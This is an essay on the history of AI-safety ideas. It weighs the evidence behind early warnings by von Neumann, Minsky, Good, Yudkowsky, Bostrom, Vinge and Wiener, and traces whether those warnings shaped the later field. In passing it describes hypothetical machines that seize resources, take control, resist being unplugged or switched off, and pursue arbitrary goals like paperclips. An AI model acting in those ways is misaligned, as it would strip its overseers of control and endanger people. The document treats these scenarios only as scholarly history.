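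Later writers have attributed more to von Neumann than Ulam did. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, found that a *Forbes* article had printed Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann dated 1958, the year after he died. The *Forbes* version omits "One conversation centered on" and has "give" where Ulam wrote "gives". These changes turn Ulam's description of a conversation into a complete sentence that von Neumann could have spoken. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* keeps Ulam's wording but introduces it with "he warned of". It also describes von Neumann as speaking of a "looming event horizon", a term from black hole physics that is not in Ulam's sentence.

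Ulam's account is good evidence that he and von Neumann once discussed accelerating technology and thought it might end human life as they knew it. It is weak evidence that von Neumann used the word "singularity", and no evidence that he applied it to AI.

### What *Life* printed about Minsky

Darrach (1970) wrote about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine's issue of 20 November 1970. He reported that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself and become a genius within a few months, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable."

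Other remarks in the article are closer to AI safety. Minsky's group at MIT expected that once a computer could program computers, another would soon be able to design a computer better than itself, and so on. Minsky feared this spiral could get out of control. He did not think people could just unplug such a machine, because switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food supply. It would also leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians, whom he thought were only about three years behind. According to Darrach, he said, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." He added that people would survive at the computers' sufferance and that, if people were lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets.

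It matters whether the quotations are accurate because, if they are, Minsky described both an intelligence explosion and a permanent loss of control in a single interview. He would also have said, as in Butler's treatise, that people would depend on the machines too much to get rid of them.

Darrach was not a careful reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, and wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking what he was thinking. Historians of AI report that Minsky later said the article had misquoted him. That denial is also second-hand, and Minsky had a reason to make it, because the forecast had plainly failed by the end of 1978. It is also unclear whether he meant to disown the remark about pets or only the dates.

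On the other side, Darrach wrote that he had checked Minsky's forecast with other researchers, and that many of them thought it too hopeful and suggested 15 years instead. He named none of them in that passage. If he did ask them, he probably didn't invent the forecast, because he was repeating it to Minsky's colleagues before it appeared in print.

Minsky's own publications support the worry reported in *Life*, but not the dates. In his 1966 article, he predicted rapid evolution once programs could really improve themselves, and left open whether people could keep control of machines cleverer than they were. He therefore believed in the spiral described in *Life*, whatever words he used to Darrach. But in a 1967 book, he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be mostly solved "within a generation", which is much longer than eight years.

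*American Heritage* (2001) quoted that line from 1967 and said Minsky had been cocky enough to add, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This nearly reverses the remark in *Life*, where being kept as pets was the lucky outcome and had no date. *American Heritage* also joined a sentence Minsky had published to one that may come from a reporter's notebook, without telling readers which was which.

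Minsky wrote a warning for publication in 1984, in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, so he can be credited with one without relying on *Life*. He began by saying that delegation in general is dangerous when people stop taking responsibility for how their wishes will be carried out. The more freedom a servant has to choose the means, he thought, the more easily things go wrong, and people may find out too late that the servant misunderstood their goals.

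Minsky considered the greatest risk to be programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to build them, both for power and to avoid the work of clarifying their own desires. He suggested that someone with three wishes from a genie might use the first to ask what to wish for.

He then warned about accidents of design and illustrated them with four pieces of fiction, in which the accident has a different cause each time. Williamson's robots want to protect people from themselves. The computer in Jones's *Colossus* protects people from an enemy. HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, decides that the crew are not good enough for the mission, and the villain of Vinge's own story has motives of its own.

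The afterword is a better statement about AI safety than the interview, because it explains how a well-meant machine could go wrong, which Darrach's quotations barely touch on. It is also much harder to dispute, since Minsky wrote it himself and had time to reconsider the wording. People still quote the interview instead, probably because it is funnier, while the afterword contains no forecast and no joke about pets.

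### The machine that wanted a proof

Minsky also gets credit for the example of a machine whose job is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine takes over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help with the proof.

The usual source for Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In discussing the risks of AI, they wrote that Minsky "once suggested" the example, but gave no date or reference. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* repeats the attribution and compares the example with the paperclip maximizer to show that two machines with unrelated goals would both try to acquire the Earth's resources. An old version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* uses the Riemann hypothesis in the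 same way, with a machine that converts all available matter into processors.

Minsky may well have said it. He was alive when the textbook came out, he knew many people in the field, and the idea sounds like him. Russell or Norvig could have heard it in a talk or over dinner. There may also be a recording or essay that nobody has connected with the textbook.

The missing date matters more than the missing wording. If Minsky gave the example in the 1980s, he was years ahead of both the paperclip maximizer and Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would all seek resources. If he gave it in 2005, he was repeating a point others had already made in print. The phrase "once suggested" fits either case, so the attribution can't show who was first.

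### Good's change of mind

After Good died in 2009, James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, went to Virginia to learn about him from his friends. Barrat describes the visit in an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), which Gizmodo published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The excerpt cuts Good's famous paragraph short, but further on Barrat restores the missing condition and complains that writers nearly always leave it out.

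Barrat asked Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant and then his close friend for about 30 years, whether Good ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said he had changed his mind about it, but she needed to look through his papers before she could say more. On Barrat's last day in town, she remembered when he had discussed it. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He submitted one, and although nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, Pendleton had a copy.

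Good wrote the note in the third person. He recalled that his 1965 paper began by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. "Those were his words during the Cold War," he wrote, "and he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He added that man would probably build the "deus ex machina in his own image". The phrase puns on the "god from a machine", who arrives by crane to resolve the plot at the end of a Greek play, and reverses the verse in Genesis about God making man.

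This evidence is much better than Ulam's because Good was describing his own opinion, in writing, at a known date. Readers have to trust Barrat only to have copied it correctly, and in principle somebody could check his version against Pendleton's copy or the one Good sent to the society. Pendleton's memory adds a little support, although she may have been remembering the note itself.

Barrat makes mistakes in his own narrative. He puts Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8, and he places Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, at MIT instead of Cornell. He also writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, although IBM had issued Good's report on the subject in June 1959. These mistakes are a reason to check his dates, but not much of a reason to think he altered a document he had in front of him.

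Barrat's interpretation of the note is more doubtful than his quotation of it. He had always grouped Good with optimists, so he calls the note a "U-turn" and writes that it "turned everything around". But Good had raised the possibility of extermination as early as 1959, and he returned to the dangers in 1965 and 1970. He had never ruled out extinction, though by 1998 he considered it more likely than he once had.

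His wording was also cautious ("suspects"), and the note is playful throughout, in keeping with a man who told friends that God sent him coincidences because he was an atheist. It is not a worked-out argument. The one reason he gave, international competition, is close to the one Cade gave in 1966.

### Who thought of the paperclips

The paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, is the best-known thought experiment in AI safety. It is only about twenty years old, and the two people who might have invented it, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have both written a great deal about AI, but there is still no agreement about who came first. LessWrong's wiki page *Paperclip Maximizer* first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and later a first mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list.

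Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with the factories spreading from the Earth into more and more of space. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003, and it was on his website about a week later. The web version is "slightly revised" from the printed one, so its exact wording may differ from that in the conference volume.

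Yudkowsky's earliest known mention of the example is in a post to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, without explaining the idea. The post came more than four months before the conference, but people usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may already have written his. Yudkowsky used the example in public first, as far as anyone has found, but the dates cannot show who thought of it first or whether one man got it from the other.

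Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's works in the paper but credited nobody with the paperclips. He may have thought of the example himself or considered it too trivial to need a reference. When Yudkowsky was asked about its origin on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, he answered, "As far as I know, it's me." In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he believed predated the March 2003 post. He remembered writing about people losing control of what an AI is trying to maximise, so that the most efficient way for it to reach its goal is to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

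The version that Yudkowsky remembers differs from Bostrom's. In Bostrom's, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal. Wiener described that problem in 1960, and his example of a bottle factory set for maximum production already resembles a paperclip maximizer. In the version that Yudkowsky remembers, people intend some other goal, and the system ends up with one that looks arbitrary to them. Wiener missed this half of the alignment problem, so evidence that someone had stated it by 2003 would be valuable.

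The post of March 2003 doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's account. It describes a mind devoted to paperclips, but doesn't mention molecules or explain how the mind came to want paperclips. Unless the older message turns up, the only evidence for what Yudkowsky originally meant is his own memory after fifteen years or more. He may be right, but people's memories of their own early ideas need checking. Good came to read the intelligence explosion into his book review of 1951, and Butler could not remember exactly what he had believed in 1863.

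The wiki's editors seem to have noticed the difficulty. They once stated as fact that the original lesson was about a system acquiring the wrong goal. They now rightly introduce that claim with "Yudkowsky has since stated".

People were already arguing about the example by 15 February 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) replied to Keith Henson on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. An earlier message in the exchange had claimed that a machine could learn everything it needed to turn the world into paperclips while its goal stayed the same. Henson objected that if the machine started thinking about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, and finally reconsider whether to hold papers together at all. His objection treats making paperclips as a means to a further purpose, but the example works only if making them is the machine's final goal.

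### What survives of the Extropians list

Many early discussions of AI risk took place on the Extropians list. The Extropians were libertarian technology optimists who, from the early days of the internet, wrote to each other about life extension, space travel, cryptography and artificial minds. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Minsky among the prominent members.

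For several years only members could read the list. They paid to join and could not copy messages to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another member, Harvey Newstrom, that the list had kept no archive of its early days. He replied, largely in capitals, that five years of posts by some of the most intelligent people on the planet had gone in the trash, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* quotes a calmer account from 2006 by Hal Finney, a cryptographer and long-standing member, who blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" and thought the lost messages might never be restored.

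The surviving messages from the extropians mailing list begin in 1996. A copy on the code-sharing site GitHub covers 1996 to 2003, and the list's official archive starts in October 2003. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes the older messages, about 130,000 from some 2,000 authors, searchable by author and topic. All 17 issues of the group's printed magazine, *Extropy*, also survive as scans.

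People disagree about whether anything is missing between the old archive and the new one. A member of the old list commented on the interactive version that the new archive begins about a year and a half after the old one stops. A gap of that length ending in October 2003 would include March 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote his paperclip post. That post survives, so at least one copy must run later than the comment implies.

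The dates on messages can also be unreliable. One folder of the archive, *Extropians*, holds 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, so some sender's computer must have had the wrong date. Even a correct date can mislead, because the message may have been sent before. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with Vinge on the list in September 1998, and a selection of 15 posts is still online. The first is dated 7 September, but Finney noted at the top that he had already sent it to the list on 21 July. Anyone using the archive to work out who said something first should therefore compare a message with the replies to it and look for earlier versions.

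The archive can prove that somebody had an idea by a certain date, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody had it sooner. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes as surprising how much members of the list had covered of the present debate about AI and existential risk by 1996. But the surviving record starts that year, so the same arguments could have been circulating on the list for years.

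The lost years probably do not explain Yudkowsky's missing message. He thought the list began in 1996 until Newstrom corrected him in 1999, which suggests that he had not been writing there before 1996. If the message exists, it is more likely to be in a later gap, on another list, or in the archive under words nobody has thought to search for.

### Which reports to trust

Ranked by how well they establish that a person said something, the kinds of evidence in these cases come out roughly as follows.

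| | Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text the person published | Minsky's afterword, 1984 | Readers can still misinterpret it |
| 2 | A dated message in an archive | Yudkowsky's paperclip post, March 2003 | Older messages may be lost |
| 3 | An unpublished text that someone else quotes | Good's note, 1998 | Few people can check the original |
| 4 | A reporter's quotations from a recent interview | Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | The reporter may have improved the wording |
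| 5 | A friend's memory of a conversation | Ulam on von Neumann | No date, and no clear speaker |
| 6 | A person's memory of their own lost text | Yudkowsky's missing message | Later ideas can change the memory |
| 7 | An attribution without a source | Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis | There is nothing to check |

The fourth and fifth places could be swapped. Darrach wrote soon after his interview but wanted a dramatic story, whereas Ulam may have waited twenty years but was careful not to claim too much. Darrach is the better source for a speaker's words, and Ulam for the general subject of a conversation.

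A weak report becomes more believable when it agrees with something the person published. Minsky's 1966 article supports the report of his spiral, and von Neumann's 1955 essay supports the report of his worry about technology. Repetition doesn't make a report more believable. Every later version of the singularity quotation, for example, goes back to one sentence that Ulam wrote from memory.

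## Did the early warnings reach the later field?

Good's argument reached the founders of modern AI safety, mostly through one essay by Vinge. Wiener's warning reached researchers in his own day, but there is hardly any evidence that these founders knew of it when they started.

Each generation may have read the warnings of the one before and taken up its concern, or later people may have worked out the idea for themselves and then looked for forerunners. Citations help show which happened, but people also pick up ideas from conversations and novels, which they rarely cite. A good place to start is 1972, when a group of AI researchers met to discuss the dangers of their work and included Good's paper in their readings.

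### Ten men at Lake Como

The group met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in New York and London. Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh University's machine intelligence department, had proposed the meeting and persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to fund it. During the war, Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where Good was his colleague and "best friend".

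John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, came as a speaker. The other researchers were Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a Scottish banker Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director grouped her with the wives. Green's outline of the discussion also leaves her out, so nobody can now tell what she contributed. The director also wrote that the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

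Michie's readings included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that did not discuss society, and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, on what computers would do to people's image of themselves. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh, did not attend, but the group discussed a paper of his. Gregory argued that a technology's important effects often have origins that nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people there fell ill.

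Powell thinks Michie chose from too narrow a circle of friends and colleagues. She points out that Good's paper is mostly about how to build an ultraintelligent machine, with little on its effects on society. She lists Wiener's 1960 paper among the broader works Michie could have used. *Science* had published that paper twelve years earlier, and it dealt with almost exactly what the group had come to discuss.

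Michie surveyed everyone on the first day and again on the last, asking how soon machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". He later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in *Nature*. So the possibility that machines would take control was familiar enough in 1972 to be included in a survey.

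Green's outline lists the risks the group identified. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values. Machine intelligence could also help "political megalomaniacs", give democracies new ways to watch and coerce their citizens, and lead to cut-throat competition between countries.

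The list, as Powell gives it, does not include an intelligence explosion. Its entries about incomprehensible systems and disregarded values are much closer to Wiener's ideas than to Good's. Michie had assigned Good, but a historian judging by resemblance alone would conclude that the group had read Wiener instead. The participants may have known Wiener's work, or they may have got the point about incomprehensible programs from Weizenbaum, who shared that worry.

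### Why the group put off action

The group suggested remedies such as government monitoring of access to large databases, and research on programs that could understand other programs. But it did not propose that anyone limit or redirect their research. All the members signed a conclusion that computing already had important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

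Powell calls the claim that it was too early to speculate "disingenuous", because the same people were willing to forecast fifty years ahead. She thinks McCarthy was relying on AI to help. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, he wrote that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better. According to Powell, Michie was worried about money. The mathematician James Lighthill was preparing an official review of British AI research that was especially critical of Michie's work. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting about threats to humanity, but by the time it took place its terms of reference also included benefits.

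The funding explanation is persuasive for Michie, but Lighthill had no say over the budgets of most of the others, who worked in the United States or Japan. Powell notes that public money for basic research was shrinking in America too, and she says working out each man's motives will take more research. Some of them may have thought they knew enough to list the dangers but not enough to do anything about them.

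Before Powell, the only history of AI to mention the meeting was a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to join because it was too soon for speculation. Powell uses the Rockefeller Foundation's records to show that he did attend, but takes his remark that it was "too early to speculate" from the same page of Boden's book. If Boden was wrong about whether McCarthy went, her report of what he said also needs checking.

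Powell blames such mistakes on a habit of dividing the history of AI into pioneers and critics. Insiders wrote the first histories, which celebrated the pioneers. Later scholars focused on Weizenbaum, who condemned AI researchers in his 1976 book for not questioning their effect on humanity. This division leaves out researchers who worried about their own work. Michie, for example, organised the meeting and kept returning to its subject for years, but he also dismissed Weizenbaum's book as "demagogy".

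Michie failed to keep the discussion going. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that it had little support among the others. He then tried and failed to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. When he later proposed an Edinburgh course that would cover the social side of AI, the only preliminary reading he recommended was a survey of researchers' forecasts, not Good's paper. Powell concludes that the group "influenced subsequent generations", but most of her evidence shows Michie struggling to interest even the original participants.

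### What Vinge had read

The next clear link is Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paragraph in it, but none of his 30 numbered sources is by Wiener, Turing or Butler. Butler's ideas may have reached him indirectly through Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which Vinge cited for its law against thinking machines. In the novel, that law follows a "Butlerian Jihad", a name that many readers take as a reference to Butler.

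Vinge also credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He could not find where Good had published it, but he clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s. If he remembered correctly, one of Good's ideas about superior minds had reached him about 25 years or more before he cited it.

Vinge may have arrived at the intelligence explosion independently of Good. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he recalled that the first story he sold in the United States, printed in 1966, had already touched on what might follow from raising intelligence above the human level. Its hero is a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. Vinge said he had "discovered" that Good had a paper from the early 1960s that did "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". He added that people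 who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently".

The word "discovered" suggests he found the paper after forming his own view, though he didn't say when. He was speaking from memory at least ten years later, but he had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, since he was playing down both his own originality and Good's influence.

In another interview, 3:AM Magazine's *time will tell*, Vinge named the science fiction writers Poul Anderson, Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov as his great inspirations for ideas about mind. Clarke could have introduced readers to Good's name, because his 1968 novel *2001* credits Minsky and Good with finding out how to generate neural networks automatically. Vinge also mentioned a 1946 story by Murray Leinster that described important features of the internet. He said the story should have influenced him but had gone right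 over his head, so even proof that someone read a text doesn't show that they took anything from it.

Citations can also omit relevant work that an author knew. Vinge almost certainly knew Minsky's 1984 warning about machines that misunderstand their purpose, because it appeared as the afterword to Vinge's own novella. But the only work by Minsky in Vinge's 1993 reference list is a book about how a mind can be made of many simpler parts.

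Good's paper became much easier to find once a copy was online, which it was by May 2001. Before then, anyone who wanted to read more than Vinge's excerpt would usually have needed a library that kept a 1960s series on computers. Vinge (2005) listed the paper again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* and thanked Robert Bradbury for the online copy.

### How Yudkowsky came to the subject

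Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* how he first met the idea. He had borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from a library and read, on page 47, that human history would reach "a kind of singularity". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published his first essay on the subject a few months later.

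The sentence that persuaded Yudkowsky is nearly the same as one in Vinge's 1983 essay. It is about the limits of prediction, not machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky does not mention Good or Wiener in his account.

The idea also came to him with little warning about its dangers. By 1998 he was no longer sure that superhuman minds would spare humanity, and thought they might take people apart "for spare atoms". He still considered the singularity the only sane course, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

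In *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" as the name for a field that would study how to build AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them. He wrote that the first AI to go through a "hard takeoff", a jump to superintelligence within hours or days, "had better be" a friendly one. The glossary entry for "hard takeoff" refers mainly to his own writings and doesn't mention Good. But a glossary entry is not a survey of earlier work, so he may have read Good by then.

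Other members of the Extropians list also started with Vinge. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 12 September 1998, Hal Finney said he had learned of the singularity from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He understood the singularity in that book to result from people merging into a group mind, not from advanced AI. That year the economist Robin Hanson published a set of comments on the singularity, in which the novelist Brin (1998) and the other contributors responded to Vinge. Readers of Vinge's 1993 essay had also seen Good's paragraph, but as a quotation within Vinge's argument.

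Later papers changed the order and put Good first. Yudkowsky and colleagues began their 2010 paper with Good and cited Vinge after him. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributed the whole thesis to Good. He explained in a footnote who Good was, adding that computer scientists remember the name for a method of estimating frequencies. It was fair to name Good first, because he had published first. But these openings don't describe how Yudkowsky came to the subject, though a reader could easily think they do.

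The 2013 paper also shows that a resemblance between ideas can wrongly suggest borrowing. Yudkowsky compared runaway improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, as von Neumann and Good had done when they wrote of a "critical size". He worked out the comparison from the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. He cited Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the atomic bomb. Anyone who knows how a reactor works could think of the same comparison.

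It is less clear what Bostrom had read. The *AI risk bibliography draft*, a list on LessWrong, dates his paper "Predictions from Philosophy?" to 1997 but notes that he last modified it in September 1998. Bostrom credited Good in 2014, which shows that he knew Good's work by then but not that he had started from it.

Yudkowsky's first essay, from 1996, presents the same difficulty because its web page was later revised. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000, which linked to the website of the Singularity Institute, founded that year. Any reference to Good in that version could also have been added after 1996.

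### What a late rise in citations would show

Yearly citation counts are an imperfect measure of how far Wiener's and Good's papers spread, because they can rise simply as the field grows. If citations of Wiener's paper stayed low for fifty years and then climbed steeply, that would show that more writers were citing him, but not that he had more influence on each of them. According to Shen and colleagues' figures, the yearly number of alignment papers grew more than twentyfold. If one in ten of these papers had cited Wiener throughout, his yearly citations from them would have grown just as much, even though researchers had become no more likely to cite him.

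The share of papers citing him would be a better measure, but it would still not show who had read him. People copy quotations from one another, as the same misquotation of Wiener in both of Gabriel's texts suggests.

Citation counts for Good's paper would be even harder to interpret. Some databases may split its citations between entries dated 1965 and 1966, and people who work on brains or language may cite it for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion.

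A late rise in citations of Good's paper would not prove that it had no earlier influence. Vinge's 1993 essay counts as one citation, the same as a passing mention in a paper nobody read, but it brought Good's paragraph to many of the people who later worked on AI safety. To measure influence, a historian would have to know who cited a paper and what they did with it.

### Signs of rediscovery

Muehlhauser remarked that he found no new idea in the old literature. One would expect this whether later researchers had inherited all the old ideas or worked them out again by themselves, so his remark does not show which happened.

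How he found the texts is better evidence of rediscovery. He relied on research assistants, and he was still posting passages in the comments after the timeline appeared. Assistants save time in any subject, but researchers who had learned their ideas from these texts would probably have already known more of them.

The long gap in alignment research after Wiener more directly supports the view that the later field rediscovered the early ideas. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the weakness of AI at the time, since making it capable was more pressing. The Serbelloni meeting, held in the middle of this gap, fits their explanation because the group put off the subject until machines improved. But the meeting also shows that some leading researchers knew about the danger of losing control, so the lack of research does not mean that everyone was unaware of it.

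### Good's influence

The best evidence that Good influenced the field is that later researchers use his phrase "intelligence explosion". Two people can independently imagine machines that design better machines, as Campbell and Good may have done, but they are unlikely to choose the same name for the result. Researchers who use the phrase almost certainly got it from Good, either directly or through someone else's work. Vinge also passed on Good's argument.

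There is much less evidence that Good made anyone worry about AI in the first place. Vinge seems to have had his own version of the idea before he found Good's paper, and Yudkowsky took up the subject because of a sentence that does not contain Good's argument. Vinge's 1993 sources also omit Good's 1959 report and 1970 article, the texts in which Good came closest to modern AI safety. By the time Muehlhauser put both on his timeline in 2012, Omohundro had published his own explanation of why a machine would resist being switched off.

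### Wiener's influence

Wiener had readers at once, including Samuel, who replied within months. In 1974 Versenyi set out to solve what he called Wiener's "slave paradox": people want a machine independent enough to reason for itself but subservient enough to pursue only their goals. He argued that they could make such a machine perfectly safe only if they knew exactly what they would want in every future situation. His article seems to have had little effect on later work, and Muehlhauser's timeline lists it only as further reading.

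Vinge's reference lists from 1993 and 2005 do not include Wiener. Russell also calls Wiener's 1960 paper "little-known", which would be odd if the field had grown out of it.

Wiener could still have had some influence through Minsky, who worked at MIT at the same time. Minsky's 1984 afterword makes much the same point as Wiener's paper, so Vinge and his readers could have learned the argument there without seeing Wiener's name. Merton called this process obliteration by incorporation. But Minsky could equally have got the point from old stories about wishes, or from Williamson. Unless a letter or an annotated copy of the paper turns up, it is more likely that the founders of the later field worked out Wiener's problem for themselves and that its writers began to quote him afterwards.
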